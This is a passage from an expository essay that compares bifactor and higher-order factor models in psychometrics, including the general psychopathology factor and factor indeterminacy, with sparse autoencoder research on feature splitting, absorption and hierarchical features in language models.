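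|---|---|---|
| Bifactor, three groups | 48 | 41.7% |
| Bifactor, four groups | 48 | 35.0% |
| Bifactor, five groups | 48 | 29.6% |
| Exploratory, two factors | 47 | 43.5% |
| Bifactor, one variable outside the groups | 47 | 31.4% |

The bifactor models with fewer groups fitted more often because larger groups contain more pairs of variables. Groups of six, five and five variables contain 35 of the 120 pairs, whose correlations the group factors can adjust. Five smaller groups contain only 18 pairs. A researcher who compares bifactor models by fit may therefore favour the one with fewer groups regardless of the data. In the bottom two rows, the exploratory model is more flexible overall, but the bifactor model fitted 6.8 per cent of the tables that the exploratory model did not.

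Bader and Moshagen reached a different conclusion in *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025; first published online in 2022). They fitted common factor models to three million random tables and found that the number of parameters accounted for most of the differences in flexibility. In their view, the usual fit indices therefore allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the competing models had different numbers of parameters, so the study could not isolate the effect of the models' form. They also object that Bader and Moshagen dropped every table for which any model failed to reach a stable solution, which removed between 33 and 78 per cent of the tables in one comparison.

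Bonifay and colleagues also object that Bader and Moshagen used only tables of positive correlations instead of covering every possible table. This objection is less convincing because mental tests and psychiatric symptoms nearly always correlate positively, so a model's ability to fit strongly negative correlations matters little for most of the studies in dispute.

### Group factors that vanish

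Even when bifactor models fit well, their loadings are often hard to interpret. Some group factors have loadings near zero, or a mix of positive and negative loadings. In 2017 Michael Eid and co-workers argued that researchers should expect such results because of how they choose their tests.

Three narrow factors are enough to show how a group factor can vanish. Suppose distress correlates at .6 with both fear and aggression, and these two correlate at .36 with each other. If one general factor explains all three correlations, distress must load on it at

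√(.6 × .6 / .36) = 1.

This leaves nothing for a distress group factor to explain, so the general factor is the same as distress. If fear and aggression correlated at only .30, the squared loading would be 1.2 and the leftover variance of distress would be −.2, which is impossible.

Eid and co-workers argue that a general factor has a clear meaning if the researcher draws domains at random from a population of interchangeable ones, and then draws tests from each. The general factor is then a person's average over all the domains in that population, and a group factor is the person's departure from that average in one domain. But psychologists deliberately choose domains such as verbal and spatial ability, which are not interchangeable. Eid and co-workers therefore recommend choosing one domain as a reference and leaving out its group factor. The general factor then represents the reference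 domain by design, and the remaining group factors represent what it does not account for in the other domains.

Bonifay and colleagues compared a model of this kind with one that has five correlated factors. Each fitted about a quarter of the random tables. Both fitted the same 15.7 per cent of the tables, and each fitted a further 7 to 10 per cent that the other did not. If only one of them fits a real data set, that is more informative than if both do.

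Estimation can also fail to recover a group factor. Asparouhov and Muthén simulated data from a higher-order model with one general and four narrow factors, and a widely used exploratory bifactor rotation merged one of the group factors with the general one. In another simulation, with four tests per group, the same rotation reached a solution in only 60 per cent of runs, and its average squared error for the general loadings was .026, compared with .003 for the higher-order method. Nearly proportional loadings cause these problems, and small groups are more likely to have them by chance. Asparouhov and Muthén recommend at least ten tests per group to be safe, but few batteries have that many.

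### The general factor of psychopathology

These problems became important in psychiatry because people with one mental disorder often have others. *The General Psychopathology Factor* describes how early models explained this with an internalizing factor, for mood and anxiety disorders, and an externalizing factor, for substance use, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. But these two factors also correlate with each other, typically between .4 and .7 according to Greene and colleagues.

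In 2014 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed a general factor of psychopathology, which they called *p* by analogy with *g*. They used symptom records for about a thousand people in Dunedin, New Zealand, covering adolescence to their late thirties. A bifactor model described the disorders better than three correlated factors for internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder. However, *p* absorbed the thought disorder group factor, which the researchers then removed.

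Greene and colleagues found 56 studies from 2010 to October 2017 that compared correlated factors with a bifactor model of psychopathology. In 53 of them (95 per cent), the researchers judged the bifactor model superior. This is much weaker support than the count suggests, because the bifactor model fits so easily.

Ashley Watts and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the loadings on *p* were markedly inconsistent across studies. If *p* depends mainly on anxiety in one study and on aggression in another, the two models have the same form, but *p* is a different factor in each. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models of Psychopathology*, which takes up the approach of Eid and co-workers, concludes that in most cases the general factor represents a specific domain rather than psychopathology in general.

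A recent survey of the general population illustrates the difficulty. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, questions from every questionnaire loaded fairly highly on the general factor, but those about intrusive thoughts and depression loaded highest. The study suggests that the factor may be something common to internalizing symptoms and thought disorder instead of *p*. Van Bork and colleagues (2017) think that research on *p* should not be expected to converge on one factor structure while several models are so similar, and that the right model may not be a factor model at all. (Disorders could also correlate because they cause one another, as abilities do in the mutualism model.)

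Defenders of *p* have replied that much of this criticism concerns one statistical model. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* argues that researchers have confused the idea of *p* with the bifactor model, although one can also represent *p* as a single factor behind every symptom or as a higher-order factor. This answers the complaint about fit well, because *p* need not depend on the bifactor model's success. But it also means that the many studies in which the bifactor model fitted best were not strong evidence for *p*.

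*On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor of psychopathology* responds to other criticisms, including that the loadings do not replicate, that a simple total of the symptoms would work as well, and that *p* may reflect the habits of the people who rate the symptoms. It argues that the factor's psychometric properties appear sound and that a genetic basis is at least possible. *Incorporating wellbeing into general factor models* reports that *p* predicts later mental illness, school performance, criminal convictions and suicide attempts, and argues that a general factor can be a useful measure of mental health even if it isn't a cause.

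In an influential 2012 review, the psychometrician Steven Reise valued bifactor models for a similar practical use. They separate what all the items share from what only a group of them shares, which helps a researcher decide whether to report a total score, separate subscores or both. But Reise and his co-workers later warned that bifactor models may fit better because they can accommodate "implausible, possibly invalid, response patterns".

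Omega hierarchical, a common measure of a general factor's strength, is the share of a total score's variance that comes from that factor. For example, suppose twelve standardized tests fall into three groups of four, and each test loads .56 on the general factor and .57 on its group factor. In the sum of the scores, the general factor contributes a variance of (12 × .56)² ≈ 45.2, the three group factors together contribute 3 × (4 × .57)² ≈ 15.6, and the unique parts contribute 12 × .36 ≈ 4.3. Omega hierarchical is therefore 45.2/65.1, or .69. The general factor accounts for only 49 per cent of the common variance of the individual tests, but it contributes most of the total score's variance because it affects all twelve tests in the same direction, while each group factor affects only four.

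*The Total Score of the Level of Personality Functioning Scale* (2025) reports an omega hierarchical of .92 for twelve subscales of a questionnaire on personality functioning, with the general factor accounting for 84 per cent of the common variance. These results are good reasons to report a total score, but they are weak evidence about causes, since a higher-order model with proportional loadings would give exactly the same figures.

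The choice of model can still affect practice. *Modeling General and Specific Abilities* notes that the variance attributed to *g* and to the specific abilities depends on the model, and that psychologists disagree about how relevant *g* is to diagnosing learning disabilities.

### What would tell the models apart

Variables from outside the battery can provide evidence that correlations among the tests do not. Suppose verbal, spatial and memory factors load .7, .6 and .5 on *g*, and income correlates at .4 with *g*. If income is related to the narrow factors only through *g*, it should correlate with them at .28, .24 and .20. A clear departure from these proportions would show that income is also related to something more specific than *g*.

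Genetic studies of mental disorders have found such departures. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* cites work that separated genetic influences shared across psychiatric disorders from those specific to each. After this separation, the genetic correlation with educational attainment increased for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and decreased for depression. This is evidence that *p* alone cannot explain how these disorders relate to education. It does not favour the bifactor model over the higher-order one, because both allow for more specific influences.

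Researchers often also ask how much the general factor and each group factor separately contribute to an outcome such as school grades. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, warn that the data may not determine the answer. Let *a* be the correlation of grades with *g*, and *b* their correlation with the verbal group factor. Grades should then correlate with the vocabulary test at .56*a* + .57*b*, and with a verbal test whose loadings are both three-quarters as large at .42*a* + .43*b*. The second expression is three-quarters of the first, so it provides no new information about *a* and *b*. If loadings are proportional in this way within every group, three groups of tests give only three independent equations, however many tests each group contains, but there are four unknown correlations, one with *g* and one with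 each group factor. The separate contributions can be estimated only if the loadings are not all proportional, and the estimates will be very imprecise if the loadings are close to proportional.

Prediction in new samples compares the models more fairly than fit in the original one. A researcher can estimate both models in one sample, keep all the loadings fixed, and compare how well they reproduce the correlations in another. A model that fitted chance patterns will do worse. But the timed tests will be timed in the new sample too, so the bifactor model could fit better again for the same irrelevant reason. Removing the time limit would be more informative. For *p*, it is useful to test whether factor scores predict later illness better than a simple count of symptoms, which could predict it well even without a common cause.

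An experiment could test the causal difference more directly by comparing a broad intervention, such as an extra year of school, with a narrow one, such as a reading programme. In the higher-order model, anything that improves verbal ability, whether through *g* or not, raises scores on the verbal tests in the same proportions, .8 to .6 to .4 in the table above. If both interventions produce the same relative gains across the verbal tests, that supports the higher-order model. If the broad intervention raises verbal analogies scores far more than their loading on verbal ability would suggest, general ability may affect that test other than through verbal ability. Nobody has an intervention that changes *g* alone, but this comparison doesn't need one. However, neither intervention can train the children on particular tests, which is hard to guarantee for a year of school.

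## Whether feature hierarchies belong to the network or the method

Researchers specify the levels in higher-order and bifactor models. With SAEs, levels seemed to appear without being specified when researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations. Bricken and colleagues found a direction for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a small dictionary. A larger dictionary had three directions instead, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. They called this feature splitting. Similarly, a direction for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into one for complex analysis and another for topology and abstract algebra.

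Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network might contain many finely divided features, which a small dictionary summarises. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, proposed instead that the network may have one feature for "the" and others for the branches of mathematics, and that a large SAE may learn their combinations because training penalises one active direction less than two. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six directions, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine directions can give each combination its own direction and activate only that one. Blue then seems to have split into three kinds of blue, though the network still represents colour and shape separately.

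### Goldberg's trees

Psychologists can draw a similar tree for almost any questionnaire. Goldberg (2006), in *Doing it all Bass-Ackwards*, proposed extracting one factor from a set of variables, then starting again with two, then three, and so on, keeping the factors within each solution uncorrelated. The branches of the tree are the correlations between people's factor scores in neighbouring solutions. Waller (2007), in *A general method for computing hierarchical component structures by Goldberg's Bass-Ackwards method*, showed how to calculate the branches from the variables' correlation matrix alone, so the tree contains no information beyond that matrix.

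The four tests from earlier sections (vocabulary, reading, puzzles and mazes) show how little a strong branch means. With principal components and varimax, the one-component solution loads equally on all four tests, and the two-component solution has a mainly verbal component and a mainly spatial one. Each of these correlates at .71 with the single component above it. The verbal tests correlate with the spatial ones at .32, but the branches would still be .71 if that correlation were .01. The first principal component always lies in the plane of the first two, so the squared correlations on the two top branches must add up to 1, and at least one branch must be .71 or stronger.

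The critical essay *Goldberg’s Fake Hierarchical Factor Analysis* makes a related point about one of Goldberg's trees, in which the branches from the general factor to the two factors below it were .79 and .62. If the general factor caused those two factors, they should correlate at .79 × .62 = .49, but the procedure required them to be uncorrelated. Goldberg knew this, and wrote that readers with a conventional idea of hierarchy might take the method "in a metaphorical sense".

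The essay recommends confirmatory models instead, because they can fail to fit the data. It reanalysed data on 25 troublesome personality traits from 2,461 students, for which other researchers had drawn a Goldberg tree with a general factor at the top. One confirmatory model had only two top factors, which correlated at .11, while another had a general factor with high loadings. The two models had identical fit, so even the stricter method did not settle whether the general factor existed.

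*Replicability-Gated Hierarchies*, a guide to software for Goldberg's method, describes the result as "a series of linked solutions, not a fitted hierarchical model". It recommends splitting the sample in half and stopping at the deepest level where every factor appears in both halves. For 25 personality questions answered by 875 people, the two halves' versions of the least stable factor correlated at .97 in the five-factor solution, .88 with six factors and .58 with seven. One factor emerged at the second level and stayed nearly unchanged down to the fifth, so the tree contains it four times. *Improving hierarchical models of individual differences* (2024) proposes removing such duplicates. These checks help decide where the tree should end, but they reveal little about the single factor at its top. That factor correlated at 1.00 between the halves, but an average of related questions could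 be just as stable.

Researchers also train SAEs of increasing size separately, then link them by comparing their feature directions. The resulting tree is no better evidence that the network has levels than Goldberg's tree is that the mind has them.

### Why sparsity leads to absorption

A broad feature and a narrow one can also interfere within a single dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while the model identified the first letters of words. One direction was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A direction for the word "short" was active instead, a pattern the researchers named feature absorption. The "short" direction had about a fifth of the main direction's alignment with "starts with S" but was five times as strongly active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first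 letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" direction, switching that direction off no longer had much effect on the model's answer.

A count shows why a sparsity penalty encourages it. The two perpendicular features from the hedging example both have strength 1. The broad one is present on 25 per cent of inputs, and the narrow one accompanies it on 5 per cent.

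| Input | Share of inputs | Active directions, features separate | Active directions, broad feature absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad feature only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average number active | | .30 | .25 |
| Average total strength | | .30 | .27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. In the absorbed one, the second direction is the sum of the two features' directions, which has length √2. Rescaling it to length 1 raises its strength to 1.41, so the average total strength is .20 + .05 × 1.41 = .27. Absorption therefore lowers the SAE's penalty, whether that penalty is on the number of active directions or their total strength.

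Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four directions on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one's direction. This happened even though the SAE had a direction for every feature, whereas hedging happens when it has too few.

They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main direction is completely inactive and a single other direction dominates. The "short" example also shows that a network can contain a level of the hierarchy that its SAE lacks. The model could spell the word, and a simple classifier trained on the same activations detected that it begins with S.

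### Dorrell's condition

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict hierarchy. The proof concerns the standard loss, with a penalty on total strength, and allows any non-negative code instead of only those a simple encoder can produce. At a local optimum, every feature *d* must satisfy

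−cos θ_d ∈ ConvexHull{ z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ / |minⱼ z̄⁽ʲ⁾| : z_d⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }.

On the left, cos θ_d lists the cosines between direction *d* and the other directions. On the right, z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ is the code for input *i* after subtracting each feature's average strength, and the division applies to each entry separately. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and everything between them. Here, the points come from inputs on which *d* is inactive. The other features must therefore vary widely enough while *d* is inactive to cover the values that the angles require.

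For two features, the region is an interval. If the second feature has average strength *m* and is sometimes inactive, its rescaled value is z/m − 1, which is −1 when it is off and 0 at its average. If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the interval shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal feature therefore never turns on only while another is active.

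A small change to the dictionary shows why such a pair is unstable. Add a little of the "dog" direction, ε times its length, to the "labrador" direction. To compensate, lower the strength of "dog" by εz, where z is the strength of "labrador". The reconstruction stays the same. The new "labrador" direction is longer by about ε cos θ, so rescaling it raises its strength by εz cos θ. The total strength changes by

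−εz(1 − cos θ),

which is a saving unless the directions coincide. Since strengths cannot be negative, the trick works only if "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is. Repeating it until "dog" reaches zero on those inputs produces the absorption in the table. Splitting is the other way out, because a dictionary with a direction for each breed and none for dogs in general has no nested pair.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features. To check that violations were possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and other kinds of text. Dorrell found no violations on English Wikipedia, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a feature for French loanwords was active so widely that it was active everywhere a grammatical feature for words like "as" was.

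The pairwise condition is easy to meet on ordinary text. If two features have perpendicular directions, the condition requires only one token on which the narrow feature reaches its average strength without the broad one. That average is low because it includes all the tokens on which the narrow feature is zero. An SAE could therefore contain many almost perfect hierarchies and still meet the condition.

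The theory also predicts that features will keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If two directions are active for an input, a single direction pointing at that input can reconstruct it with less total activation. With enough entries, the best dictionary therefore has a separate direction for every distinct direction in the data. The fine distinctions in a large dictionary may reflect its size more than any units the network uses.

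But training may not reach an optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placed 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, paired them up, and varied the share of pairs that were nested. None of 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair, even when every pair was nested. Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure gave the same result. The 200 SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the direction closest to a typical feature had a cosine of only .5 to .7 with it, and the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. This problem was harder than the one with four features in 50 dimensions, because up to eight features were active at once on average. The results show that an SAE can fail to find a hierarchy for reasons unrelated to absorption.

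### Dictionaries of different sizes

If larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones, every new direction should have one broader parent. Leask and colleagues checked this using eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 directions each. They added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If a new direction supplied content the smaller SAE lacked, the reconstruction improved. If it duplicated existing directions, the reconstruction got worse because the SAE now added the same content twice.

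In the SAE with 1,536 directions, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about .3 with it. Other directions in larger SAEs resembled several directions in a smaller one, as a direction for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Because some new directions had no parent and others had several, a tree does not describe how dictionaries grow.

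They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for 55 per cent of the variance of the directions.

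Cattell did something similar when he factor-analysed his own factors, but he used the correlations between people's scores. A meta-SAE uses the overlap between directions, which need not match how often features occur together. Its parts are also not always broader categories. The parts of an Einstein feature, for example, include "German" and "scientist", which are categories he belongs to, but also "electricity", which is not. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits their task. They tested two models and no very large SAEs, but larger ones would not obviously help, because the theory predicts that features will keep splitting indefinitely.

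### Parent and child directions

Better evidence for real hierarchy comes from directions that researchers find without an SAE. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues started from what a concept's direction should do. Moving a representation from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without making it any less an animal. The direction for "bird" should therefore consist of the direction for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it:

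bird = animal + r, where animal · r = 0.

They found approximately this geometry in the vectors a language model uses to score possible next words.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of the pattern. Nava and Wyart used WordNet, a database in which lexicographers arranged words into a tree by kind, and found that words close together in the tree also occur together more often in text. If how often two words co-occur depends only on their distance in the tree, the principal components of the word vectors must separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For a small tree of organisms, the first component is roughly the same for all words, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The prediction held for word2vec, a simple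 method that learns vectors from co-occurrence, and for the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

The four mental tests have the same sequence of components. The first weights all tests equally and has a variance of 2.28. The second contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial tests and has a variance of 1.00. The last two contrast the tests within each pair and have variances of .36 each. Yet a model with two correlated factors and no general factor reproduces the tests' correlations exactly. Components that run from coarse to fine show that the variables form clusters within clusters, but several models can explain that pattern.

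Still, this hierarchy is more than a product of the method, because the lexicographers built their tree without looking at the vectors. Goldberg's procedure, by contrast, builds its tree from the data it describes. The levels are a real property of language, and the model's vectors reflect them. Nava and Wyart cast doubt only on whether the model needs a special mechanism for hierarchy.

The word-vector studies mostly cover concepts that fit in one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to names such as Babe Ruth, using a linear map from the name's representation in an earlier layer to its category's representation in a later one. It also distinguishes recovering and steering a category from the harder test of whether an edit is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if an edit changed Babe Ruth from a baseball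 player to a physicist, the model should also stop classifying him as an athlete.

### Autoencoders with built-in levels

Some researchers have changed the SAE so that broad features survive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the nested SAEs mentioned earlier, which must reconstruct the input from the first group of directions alone, then from the first and second groups together, and so on. In the worked count above, switching off the broad feature whenever the narrow one is present would raise the first group's squared error on those inputs from 1 to 2, which discourages absorption. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that another training run will find the same useful features.

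*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an older method for finding sparse codes. The encoder chooses the direction that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this recovered structure that ordinary SAEs missed. But the remainder after each subtraction is perpendicular to the direction just used, so later directions tend to be roughly perpendicular to earlier ones. Perpendicular refinements found with this encoder are therefore weak evidence for Park and colleagues' geometry.

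*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree into the sparse code. Each narrow feature has an assigned parent, and a gate sets the feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive. An optimal ordinary dictionary cannot contain such nested pairs, but the gate maintains them here. Because the gate guarantees that a child is never active without its parent, finding this pattern is not a discovery about the network.

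Cao and colleagues also showed that this pattern is a poor sign of a shared meaning in any SAE. A feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", was always weakly active when a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Another feature was active on a fifth of all tokens and so looked like the parent of many unrelated features. They therefore added a second requirement, that the parent's and the child's directions both align with that of a classifier trained to detect the narrow feature. By this combined standard, Tree SAEs found many more parent-child pairs than earlier designs, while doing about as well on other benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their training loss also pushes parent and child directions towards meeting the second requirement.

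During training, the procedure moves inactive children to parents that are often active or leave large errors. This keeps the dictionary in use, but a feature's place in the tree then partly depends on which parents needed more children.

These designs differ in how a broad feature contributes to the activation vector, much as higher-order and bifactor models differ in how the general factor affects test scores.

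| Method | How the broad feature contributes | Closest factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE after splitting, with a meta-SAE | only through narrow directions that contain it | higher-order |
| Matryoshka SAE | through its own direction, alongside narrow ones | bifactor |
| Matching pursuit | through its own direction, often subtracted first | bifactor |
| Tree SAE | through its own direction, and by allowing its children to activate | bifactor, but with dependent scores |
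| Goldberg's procedure | no joint model of the levels | neither |

The match with the bifactor model is only partial, because that model requires the general and group factors to be uncorrelated, while the dog and labrador features are correlated because every labrador is a dog. One can also translate between the two forms, as Schmid and Leiman did for test scores. Suppose a split dictionary has the direction v + αr for labradors, where v is the part common to all dogs, r is specific to labradors, and α sets the size of the specific part. Activating this direction with strength z gives the same vector as activating v with strength z and r with strength αz. The first description uses one active direction instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favors it regardless of how the network works.

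### Separating imposed from discovered levels

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used directions of this form to calculate when a broad direction should replace the narrow ones. If *k* children are active at once, an SAE can use a direction for each, with no error and a penalty of λk. Or it can use only the parent, with a squared error of α²k and a penalty of λ. The parent is cheaper when

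λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α² = .5, the threshold is 1 for two active children and .67 for four. They call this absorption too, though here the broad feature absorbs the narrow ones, the reverse of what happened to "short". With one active child, the parent never gives a lower loss, which limits what the formula can explain in ordinary text, where a token usually names one fruit. They also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α² if it fixes the first direction to the parent. A researcher could therefore make narrow features disappear sooner just by changing the training method.

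The test on real SAEs for Pythia-160m used families of words from WordNet, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. It measured how much better a dictionary matched a family's shared direction than the directions of the family's members, and compared this gap across families with the theory's predictions. The preregistered measure had mostly reflected family size, so a new one was developed on 50 families and then frozen. On new families, the gap still followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −.61 in layer 6 and −.91 in layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the words matched the predictions as well.

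The random regroupings are the same kind of test as Horn and Knapp's random theories, which Guilford's model failed and this result passes. This is good evidence that the dictionaries reflect real families of words, although the regroupings were not matched to the true families on some properties, such as word frequency, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence for separate levels within a family is weaker. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely, but the typical effect of adding a child direction was the same, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the family as a whole.

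A more direct test would be whether the broad and narrow parts vary separately. If "labrador" is one unit in the network, every token about labradors should contain the dog part and the labrador part in the same ratio, 1 to α. If they are two features, the ratio should change with context, for instance when a passage depends on the animal being a dog but not on its breed. If the ratio never changes, we cannot use the activations to distinguish the two descriptions.

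The SAEs with built-in levels also need a test on data without a hierarchy. Plascencia's artificial features would suit this because the researcher can set the share of nested pairs to zero. A Tree SAE would still assign parents to its narrow features. If these parent-child pairs scored as well on data without nesting as on strongly nested data, the score would be measuring the SAE's design.

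## Whether factor scores and feature activations are determined

Even when a psychologist has settled the number of factors, the axes and every loading, the tests don't determine how much of a factor any one person has. Steiger's 1994 chapter *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s* separates this problem, called factor indeterminacy, from two others that textbooks often confuse with it. The correlations may allow more than one set of unique variances, and even when they allow only one, an analyst can still rotate the loadings. Factor indeterminacy remains after both problems are solved. It is easiest to see with a single factor, because there is nothing to rotate.

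### How much of a factor the tests fix

Let test *j* load λⱼ on a factor ξ with variance 1. Dividing the test score by its loading gives

xⱼ/λⱼ = ξ + εⱼ/λⱼ,

which is the factor plus an error with variance (1 − λⱼ²)/λⱼ². The precision of such a reading is 1 divided by its error variance. Since the errors of different tests are uncorrelated, their precisions add up to

S = Σⱼ λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²).

The factor's known variance in the population contributes a further precision of 1. The best linear estimate of the factor, written ξ̂, therefore leaves a variance of 1/(1 + S) unexplained and captures a share

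ρ² = S/(1 + S).

If three tests each load .5 on the factor, each adds .25/.75, or a third, to S, so S is 1 and ρ² is .5. The best estimate of the factor, ξ̂, is then a person's average score on the three tests, which has a variance of .5. The factor has a variance of 1, so the other .5 can come from any variable u with that variance that is unrelated to the scores, as in Johnson's example. Every valid version of the factor therefore has the form ξ̂ + u.

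We could even toss a coin for each person, adding .71 to the average for heads and subtracting .71 for tails. The result correlates at .5 with every test. If we subtract its contribution from the test scores, the remainders are uncorrelated, as the model requires. Suppose Anna and Ben both average .3, and Anna's coin lands heads and Ben's tails. Anna's factor score is then 1.01 and Ben's is −.41. Reversing every coin gives another valid version, in which Ben is far ahead of Anna. (If the factor has to be bell-shaped, bell-shaped random numbers can replace the coins.)

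The two versions, ξ̂ + u and ξ̂ − u, have a correlation of ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or

2ρ² − 1,

and no two valid versions correlate less than this. For the three tests, the lowest correlation is 0. For six tests that each load .6, S is 6 × .36/.64 = 3.38, which gives a ρ² of .77 and a lowest correlation of .54.

| Tests | S | Share determined, ρ² | Lowest correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three loading .5 | 1.0 | .50 | 0 |
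| Johnson's four (.8, .6, .5, .4) | 2.9 | .74 | .48 |
| Six loading .6 | 3.4 | .77 | .54 |
| Spearman's six school measures | 19.8 | .95 | .90 |
| Thirty-four loading .6 | 19.1 | .95 | .90 |

Spearman's battery does as well as thirty-four ordinary tests mainly because of Classics, whose loading of .96 contributes 11.8 to S. That loading is quite uncertain because it was estimated from thirty-three boys. If the loading were .90, the lowest correlation would be .85.

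Peeters describes the valid versions of the factor as forming a cone around the estimate ξ̂. If we again draw variables as arrows whose angles represent their correlations, every version makes the same angle with ξ̂. For the three tests this angle is 45 degrees, so versions on opposite sides of the cone are at right angles. For the six tests it is about 29 degrees, and opposite versions are 57 degrees apart. Better tests, or more of them, make the cone narrower.

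Johnson pointed out that the estimate at the centre of the cone does not satisfy the model. In the three-test example, it has half the variance it should have, and subtracting its contribution from the test scores leaves remainders that correlate at −.20 instead of 0.

### Equal fit, unequal determinacy

With several factors, the unexplained variances are the diagonal entries of the matrix

(Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹,

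which reduces to 1/(1 + S) when there is only one factor. Applying Peeters's formula to the three models of vocabulary, reading, puzzles and mazes shows that models with the same fit can differ greatly in how well the tests determine their factors.

| Model of the four tests | Factor | Share determined | Lowest correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated factors | verbal | .79 | .58 |
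| Two uncorrelated factors | mainly verbal | .74 | .48 |
| General and group factors | general | .56 | .12 |
| General and group factors | verbal group | .46 | −.08 |

The factors are least well determined in the last model because it derives three of them from the same four scores. Two psychologists could give the same children scores on the verbal group factor that correlate slightly negatively, and both sets would satisfy the model exactly. Writing the model in higher-order form doesn't make the general factor better determined, because the tests' loadings on it stay the same. Peeters expects higher-order factors to be poorly determined in general, because each has only a few narrower factors below it.

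In the early 1970s, Peter Schönemann looked at the average over all of a model's factors, unique as well as common. With *p* tests and *m* uncorrelated common factors, the model has *p* + *m* unknowns for each person, and the tests supply *p* numbers. On average they determine a share *p*/(*p* + *m*) of each factor's variance, so the lowest correlations average

(p − m)/(p + m).

For p tests and m uncorrelated common factors, the minimum average correlation between equivalent sets of factors is (p − m)/(p + m). This is .33 for four tests with two common factors and .14 with three. The loadings don't enter the formula, so better tests can only shift determinacy from the unique factors to the common ones. *Some new results on factor indeterminacy* (Schönemann and Wang, 1972) derives bounds for correlated factors, and these bounds also depend on the correlations among the factors.

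### Unknown scores or no such scores

The mathematician Edwin B. Wilson discovered the problem when he read Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* (1927). In his 1928 review, he pointed out that several different constructed variables could all serve as *g*. He tried to explain this to Spearman and the other guests at a Harvard dinner, but none of them could follow the argument. In the 1930s, H. T. H. Piaggio split *g* into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Louis Guttman extended these results to correlated factors in 1955 and proposed an index of the problem, the lowest correlation in the tables above.

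A low value on Guttman's index makes both the meaning of a factor and people's scores on it uncertain. Psychologists name a factor from its loadings, and every valid version of the factor has the same loadings. If two versions can be uncorrelated, the loadings do not establish which one "verbal ability" refers to.

In the 1980s David Bartholomew replied that this was ordinary uncertainty, no more paradoxical than any other imprecise measurement. He treated the factor as a random variable, so a person's test scores give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each factor score is given the data. If three tests each load .5 on the factor, someone with an average test score of .3 has a 95 per cent probability of a factor score between −1.1 and 1.7.

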